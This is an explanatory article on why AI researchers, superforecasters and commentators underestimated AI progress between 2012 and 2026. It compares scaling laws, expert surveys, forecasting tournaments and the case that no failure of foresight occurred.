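# Why AI Researchers and Commentators Did Not Foresee the Pace of AI Progress

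## What there was to foresee

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. From about 2012, and most sharply after 2020, it advanced faster than most researchers, professional forecasters and commentators had expected. In 2012 the best neural networks could sort photographs into categories, with many mistakes. By 2026 their successors had written software and settled open problems in mathematics. Explanations for the surprise range from missing evidence to the habits of the research community, and some people deny that there was a failure of foresight. Judging these views requires knowing roughly how the technology works, what happened when, and the several different things a forecaster could have got wrong.

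### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Numbers go in, such as the brightness of every point in a photograph, and pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the total (commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters. Programmers don't choose their values, which start out random and are adjusted by training. A computer runs some examples through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this many times with fresh examples. Training networks with many layers is called deep learning. Researchers want these networks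 to achieve generalisation, meaning good performance on cases that were not in the training data.

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the stage called pretraining, the model is trained to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss, which measures its error, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Lower is better, but the loss can never reach zero because no real text is perfectly predictable.

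Compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Its training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020). One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, so the total is about 3 × 10²³ operations. That was a record for a language model, but only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned to play a single board game.

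Symbolic AI, the long-standing rival of neural networks, builds intelligence out of explicit rules and representations that people write. A symbolic medical program, for example, contains statements linking symptoms to diseases, and a separate piece of software draws conclusions from them. Connectionism is the opposing expectation that intelligence will come from networks of simple units that learn. The choice between them affects what a forecaster watches. Under the symbolic approach, progress has to wait until people understand how reasoning or language works well enough to write it down, whereas under connectionism it may require little more than data and cheaper computers.

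The scaling hypothesis is a stronger claim than connectionism. It holds that enlarging simple learning systems, along with their data and compute, is enough or nearly enough to produce general intelligence. A committed connectionist can reject it, believing that someone must first invent better kinds of network. In 2020, Gwern described it as an old, unpopular idea that a few pioneers had held and OpenAI was betting on.

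### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is humbler than the scaling hypothesis. It is a measured regularity: train a series of models of different sizes, plot the loss of each against its compute, and the points fall close to a smooth curve. For GPT-3 and its smaller siblings Gwern quotes the formula

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

where C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's 3,640 gives a loss of about 1.73. Now multiply the compute by a thousand. Because the formula is a power law, the new loss is the old one times 1000^−0.048, which is 0.718. The loss drops to about 1.24, a fall of 28%, and it would be 28% from any other starting point too. Each tenfold increase takes off about a tenth. To halve the loss one would need nearly two million times the compute.

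These are poor returns by ordinary standards, and someone looking only at the exponent might have concluded that the approach would soon become unaffordable. A thousand times GPT-3's compute is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a very large training run even in 2026. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Those models are far more capable than GPT-3, with at most about 300 times its compute. Part of the difference comes from algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance, which a formula based on raw compute leaves out.

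The formula also predicts only loss, which measures how well a model guesses text, and not whether the model can do arithmetic, translate or program. Gwern explained why a small fall in loss might still matter a great deal by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. A program guessing characters at random needs 8 bits of information to correct each guess. Knowing how common each letter is brings that down to about 5 bits, correct spelling to 3 or 4, and a sense of which words go together to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains are tiny. Always matching "she" to a woman's name saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of whether a person in a story is alive or dead saves far less. Gwern estimated that people need about 0.7 bits on the same task. So most of what a reader would call understanding comes from the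 last small reductions in loss, which barely change the average over all characters.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal loss figures in November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued that progress in pretraining is the key to understanding how AI advances. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, fluent conversation came with GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99, and productive step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4 at about 0.91. What OpenAI regards as transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. (OpenAI measured these losses on its own program code, so they are not comparable with GPT-3's 1.73.) The loss therefore fell by only about a fifth between the original ChatGPT and the threshold of those later abilities, which is a reason to take small improvements seriously. But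 Pachocki conceded that nobody could have predicted the abilities from the loss figures, and he does not know what further reductions will bring.

Two models with the same loss can also differ widely in what they do, because developers train them further after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the main technique for this, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Loss does not register this stage, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noted in his reply to Pachocki. The figures that IT之家 took from Kaplan's reply set the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index, a single number that combines results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems):

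| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in ability, so ranking them by even a perfect forecast of loss would have given the wrong order of ability.

### From 2012 to the end of 2026

The usual starting point is 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs name the main object in a photograph. The right name was missing from their network's five best guesses for about 15% of photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years deep learning had become the main method in research on images and speech.

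GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Earlier networks needed special training for each new task, but GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, though its designers had trained it only to predict the next token and had built in no mechanism for this. Gwern remarked at the time on how little interest researchers showed. The general public encountered the technology in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3.5 further trained for conversation.

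The next change came in late 2024 with reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the first to become widely known. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, so that they spend more compute on harder questions. The research institute Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis of four measures of capability, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three and connected the acceleration with reasoning models. The dates fit only loosely, since the estimated break comes some months before o1, but OpenAI's pretraining loss figures also support the connection. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost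 three years apart, so nearly all of the company's gains in that period must have come from later training and from reasoning.

By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

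Then pretraining sped up as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to figures OpenAI gave the research organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The fit is based on at most 13 models and one company's code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but grants is possible. OpenAI credits the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing the research.

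AI seems to play a larger role in its own development at Anthropic. Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the company's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot check it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models and Anthropic's had each doubled their pace of improvement once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If so, Anthropic's speed-up may instead be the effect of reasoning models arriving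 there a year later than at OpenAI.

By the end of 2026, new models were appearing every few days. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counted twelve major ones from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November. They included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (dates from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2, using tools such as web search, answers 74.2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic problems. In mathematics, OpenAI had been giving its models open research problems for more than a year. The breakthrough came after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and by Pachocki's account, answers to long-standing questions then arrived one after another.

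### The method, the speed and the economic effect

People who say experts "missed" all this may mean any of three mistakes, and a forecaster could make one without the others.

In 2012, and still in 2020, one could reasonably doubt that predicting text would lead to anything like reasoning. Gwern, who became one of the best-known advocates of scaling, had found the argument for it unconvincing for years. The subtle parts of language might have needed more text than exists, or networks vastly larger than anyone could build. Even just before GPT-3, he thought the gains might be tailing off by about 100 billion parameters.

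Somebody who was right about the method could still have been badly wrong about the speed. Predicting a date required estimates of how much money companies would spend, how quickly algorithms would improve and what a model with a given loss would be able to do in practice. Scaling laws helped only with predicting loss from compute. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, said the same of OpenAI's whole curve when the company published it six years later. Even a forecaster who could predict which abilities would come from pretraining would have needed to anticipate reasoning models separately.

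The effect of AI on the economy also depends on what firms and workers do with the systems. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (Mokski and Sarkar, 2026) found that its business customers' weekly requests to its most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active user between April and November 2026. Across 19 kinds of department, use tended to grow faster where a new model had improved more on benchmark tasks resembling the department's work, but the correlation was only 0.34, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation. Use also doesn't measure output or employment. An economist could therefore have correctly predicted modest effects on economic growth while a computer scientist was wrong about what machines would be able to do.

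A disagreement about what AI is progressing towards underlies all three. General intelligence, or AGI, here means the ability to do most of the intellectual tasks that people do, but definitions vary and each forecast has to be read with its own. In September 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the "AGI era". International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) carried the claim in its headline, but others dispute it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "general-purpose AI", which requires only that a system can perform a wide variety of tasks. They call its abilities "jagged" because the systems they reviewed answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a simple mistake in a long piece of work. For someone who takes such failures as a sign that the underlying ability is missing, high benchmark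 scores do not settle whether general intelligence is any closer, and a forecast that put it decades away may still turn out to be right.

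## How forecasts compared with what happened

In 2026 the panel behind the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence concluded that few people had predicted even five years earlier where AI would be by then (reported in Smith 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). Most forecasts in surveys and forecasting tournaments concern the speed of progress, and most of those that can now be checked predicted progress would be slower than it was. The errors were largest in mathematics and programming. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate, and one group of researchers expected more progress in games and robotics than occurred.

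The best-known forecasts give a date for machines that match people at everything, and those dates have not yet arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The only evidence of error so far is indirect, in that researchers have since revised these dates substantially.

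### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 1973 Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach human level. Almost all expected it to take at least 20 years, and their answers split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and longer, according to a summary that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in his 2016 review of AI forecasting.

The longest consistent series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has run four surveys of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to judge what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it. The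 table gives the year by which their combined answers put the chance of HLMI at 50%. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's article on the latest survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
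| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The date that surveyed researchers forecast barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 was released in that time. It then moved twelve years earlier in little more than a year, and another five years earlier in the year after that. Forecasters who have fully accounted for the evidence have no reason to expect their next revision to go in one direction rather than the other. All three of these revisions moved the date earlier, which suggests that the older forecasts were too late, at least in the judgment of the researchers surveyed later.

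However, Grace's team drew on two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, as AI Impacts notes, so a change in the sample may account for part of the jump. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses for the December 2024 survey, and about 10% replied. The sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Although the results appeared in September 2026, even the newest forecasts in the table were made before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

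The surveys also covered narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 Planned Obsolescence essay on the forecasting record, finds that the researchers surveyed in 2016 were reasonably well calibrated overall, meaning that things happened about as often as their probabilities implied. But progress in language and programming came sooner than they expected, and progress in games and robotics came later. For instance, they expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as a standard sorting routine, in about 2026, and it did so in 2021.

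The forecasts in the 2022 survey were worse. Respondents, who answered a few months before ChatGPT came out, expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or beat an expert at answering factual questions that anyone could look up. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. By the next survey, researchers had become bolder about the near term. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents gave at least an even chance by 2028 to an AI that builds a payment-processing website from scratch, and to one that writes a song listeners cannot tell from a popular musician's new release.

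### How the wording moves the date

Some respondents instead forecast the full automation of labour, when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for full automation should be close to the date for HLMI. In December 2024 the forecasts were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, a gap of 56 years. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and more than a century in 2022.

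Nobody has satisfactorily explained this gap. Sarma and colleagues consider full automation more demanding because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a delay, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines full automation in terms of feasibility too. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect the world to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for generations. He suspects that they have not thought very hard about it, and he notes that the researchers who ran the survey are also puzzled. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need be inconsistent, but as a group they have no settled view of the date. If machines could do everything by 2035, one answer would be seven years too late and the other would be 63 years too late.

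AI Impacts asks some people how likely HLMI is by a given year and others in which year it will reach a given probability. According to Sarma and colleagues, even a framing difference like this can shift the estimate by ten to fifteen years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysing the answers also requires judgement calls. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts have to decide how to fit a continuous curve to each set and how to combine the curves into one.

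Comparing surveys with different definitions is even riskier. For a 2014 study, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when a system would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median date for an even chance was 2050, eleven years earlier than in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which was about machines doing every task better than people. That is a much higher bar, so the later date does not mean the field had grown more pessimistic.

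So a survey's headline date is weak evidence of what researchers believe. Changes between surveys that use the same questions are stronger evidence, and the direction of change does not depend on which question one prefers. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for full automation also moved 48 years earlier.

### Tournaments with scored answers

Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid most of these problems, because each question has a numerical answer and a set date for checking it. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in such tournaments) predicted the best scores AI would achieve by June 2022 on two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong high-school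 students.

Steinhardt's forecasters expected the record on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. On MATH they expected a rise from 7% to about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The record reached 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. The people who built MATH had written that scores rose very slowly with model size and that real progress would need better algorithms. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than his forecasters did. He said their prediction of 52% by 2025 surprised him and that his own range might not have included 50%. He also believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did.

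The apparent size of the forecasting error on MATH depends a good deal on where the deadline fell, because progress on a single benchmark comes in sudden jumps. Google's Minerva model achieved the 50% score, and the paper describing it came out one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although that paper also mentions an unpublished result of around 20%. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the superforecasters' 13% would have counted as too optimistic.

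After one bad miss, Steinhardt corrected his expectations for the same two benchmarks when he forecast them again in mid-2022, this time for July 2023. His central guess was the 50th percentile of the range he gave. Planned Obsolescence reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile and the MMLU result at the 66th.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Superforecasters and subject specialists made forecasts about AI and other possible dangers, then debated and revised them. The institute scored the short-term questions in 2025. In July of that year, systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to an AI doing so by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Across four AI questions (the olympiad,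 MATH, MMLU and a test of reading long texts), the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%.

Both groups also underestimated training costs. They predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. A reader of the tournament report pointed out in a comment on Planned Obsolescence's essay that the specialists had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussion, which made their forecasts less accurate.

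### The standing panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), its first report, found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning of. The experts' disagreement with one another was about as large as each expert's own uncertainty. The public expected less than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, the median expert thought that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

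Most LEAP questions run to 2030 or later. One that came due sooner concerns the 80% time horizon, which METR measures. This is the length of the longest software task that a model completes four times out of five, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart. Benjamin Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the record passed three hours in April. Forecasters had seen a year of rapid progress and expected the figure to double in eight months,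 but they still underestimated the pace. This time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, predicting eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

LEAP also had a wording problem. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that the fastest one matched reality best. The average expert answered 23%. The first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the text after readers objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

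### Todd's scores for 2025 and 2026

Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the LEAP panel, compared several groups of forecasters over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and only the company leaders tended to be too optimistic. He scored himself too, using an essay of March 2025 and the forecasts he made for LEAP that August. The main results were these:

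| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
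| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was too low, but it was well above the average of the experts, the superforecasters and the public, so most of them missed by even more. His only forecast that may prove too high is that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. He says he underestimated the pace of progress mainly because he doubted that the faster trend since 2024 would last.

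Todd has a stake in the result, because he argued in the March 2025 essay that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he does mark himself down, and he gives figures that readers can check. A bigger problem is that his misses are not independent. An advance such as reasoning models raises scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks at once, so one unforeseen improvement can produce three failed forecasts. His scorecard also includes a success, since most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

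### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The heads of AI companies have made the clearest errors in the other direction. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later that was not true of the software industry as a whole. Todd thinks such claims were only a little early, and that reading "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months" would have worked pretty well. That is generous in one respect, since eighteen months is three times as long as six, but a year's delay is small compared with the decades by which some researchers have had to revise their answers. The leaders' boldest economic claims can't yet be judged. Some of them have warned that by 2030 unemployment will be at least 10 to 20%, whereas the median LEAP expert forecasts that white-collar employment will have grown by 2% (Wladawsky-Berger,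 2025).

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. It describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. Todd says that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, which still makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. The scenario showed what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later. Those medians have since moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all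 its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

Predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues describe a long-run shift in its users' forecasts for general AI, from about fifty years away to about five, even for questions that require skill in robotics. But the median date for the "first general AI system", one of the questions with a robotics test, moved from about 2031 in early 2025 to October 2032 by July 2026. The question is still open, so the later date may prove more accurate. The slip shows that forecasters don't always shorten their timelines when benchmark scores rise quickly.

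### Outcomes that nobody has confirmed

The biggest miss may be in mathematics, if a proof that mathematicians have not finished checking is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations describing fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that the solution still lacks formal validation, which could take several years.

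If the proof holds, almost everybody was wrong by a wide margin. The researchers in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem of this kind in about 2054. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030, and a 60% chance that it would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted such progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Even if the proof fails, the surveys probably underestimated progress in mathematics. Todd counts hundreds of other important open problems that AI had solved by October, although many of those claims also come from OpenAI.

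METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is just as hard to score. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the implied speed-up from AI itself "very unexpected". If METR is right, the world is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. The group now expects an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. If METR's estimate holds up, even the most aggressive forecasters underestimated the pace. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that METR's report, with Anthropic's redactions, "is missing too much".

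Researchers also disagree about whether general AI already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 of them, defining general AI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already existed, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but with opinion this divided, a forecast of when general AI will arrive cannot be scored.

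On the questions that have been settled, the groups fall roughly in this order, from those furthest behind events to those ahead of them:

| Group | Direction of error | Clearest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Far too slow | 13% forecast on MATH against 50%; 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 |
| General public | Far too slow | 3-hour time horizon expected by the end of 2026, reached in April |
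| Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys | Too slow on language and programming; too fast on games and robotics in 2016 | Simple Python programs expected in 2026, achieved in 2021; essay writing expected to take years, achieved in months |
| Specialists in the 2022 tournament and on LEAP | Too slow, though less so than superforecasters in the tournament | 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025; 3.4-hour time horizon expected by the end of 2026 |
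| Todd | Too slow on mathematics and programming; roughly right on time horizons | 32% forecast on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, against 94% by September |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | Slightly too fast overall; too slow on revenue | Events at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace |
| Company leaders | Too fast, usually by a year or less | "Six months" turning into six to eighteen |

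## The case that there was no failure

Some well-informed people see no failure of foresight in this record, and they give four reasons. The first is that AI researchers had a long history of promising too much, so doubt was sensible. The second is that the recent gains, though impressive, are not gains in general intelligence. The third is that AI's effect on the world is what matters, and that effect has been small. The fourth is that bad forecasts seem so common only because people remember the ones that now look foolish. Someone who makes one of these arguments may well reject another.

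### A history of over-prediction

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who helped found MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Rodney Brooks (2017), a roboticist who once ran the same laboratory, argued that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s, and believed they were doing so again.

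The best-known recent example comes from Geoffrey Hinton, whose team won the ImageNet competition in 2012. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* quotes him as saying, "I think we should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although The New Republic also quotes him saying it might take ten. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans recalls no pushback from Richard Sutton or Yoshua Bengio, two other eminent researchers who shared the stage.

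Radiologists prospered. The Mayo Clinic had about 260 of them in 2016 and more than 400 by 2025, even though its radiology department was using over 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. The average salary for radiologists in the United States was $571,000 in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

Hinton explained his mistake in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He said first that "health care is elastic", meaning that hospitals order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper. If AI lets a radiologist read twice as many scans in a day and hospitals respond by ordering three times as many, they need 50% more radiologists. He also said he hadn't known what radiologists do. He had based his picture of the profession on a former student who, in Townhall's transcription,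 "didn't particularly like people" and had found a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

Hinton's forecast about the software's ability roughly held, at least on his ten-year hedge. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes the software in 2026 as matching or exceeding the performance of human physicians. But his forecast about radiologists' employment failed completely. The case is therefore good evidence that AI researchers misjudge other people's jobs, but it does little to show that they overestimate their own technology.

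Self-driving cars are a better example, because there the technology itself was late. *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, c. 2023), by the software engineer Steve Newman, points out that sixteen years after a celebrated American contest for driverless vehicles, cars had covered millions of miles with nobody at the wheel but were still not ready for general use. Newman argues that some problems show their full size only gradually. Developers can't learn how a car handles windblown rubbish until it can keep to its lane, and it won't drive far enough to encounter many fire engines until it can handle the rubbish. He knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Waymo has since opened driverless taxi services in several American cities, most of them with mild winters.

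None of this conflicts with the forecasts that proved too slow. In the 1960s, Simon and Minsky predicted general human-level ability. The car companies promised a product that has to work safely among pedestrians and in snow. The forecasts that proved too slow date from 2016 to 2026 and mostly concerned language, mathematics and programming. Researchers surveyed in 2016 made both errors in the same questionnaire, expecting progress that was too slow in programming and too fast in robotics. Brooks quotes the futurist Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. A forecaster who had learned from Simon's mistake to add a few decades to every date would have done well in 1970 but been too slow in 2022.

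The early record is also less one-sided than the famous quotations from Simon and Minsky suggest. Both men were eminent but may not have been typical. Almost all the computer scientists Donald Michie questioned in 1973 were more cautious.

### Progress, but not towards general intelligence

Gary Marcus has argued for years that enlarging language models will not produce general intelligence, because the models will stay unreliable about facts, reasoning and unfamiliar situations. He published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He claimed vindication, writing "I said it would never work. It didn't," in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, after the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025.

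His forecasts have a mixed record. The wall was not where his 2022 title put it, since the record on the MATH benchmark jumped three months later. His claim that scaling alone would not be enough has held up better, if scaling means only larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 owed little to pretraining. But pretraining sped up in early 2026, within months of his declaring it dead, and OpenAI's strongest results in mathematics followed.

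In the summer of 2025 Marcus also drew up a list of things language models could not do reliably, which he published the following year in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. It included telling the time, counting letters, sticking to legal moves in chess and judging how likely their own beliefs were to be true. He wrote that expecting all these faults to disappear within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That period ends in the summer of 2028, so he may yet be right. In the same list he wrote that he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete scientists and technologists except in "menial work, like autocomplete for coding", but a year later even prominent critics of AI hype accepted that it was writing most code.

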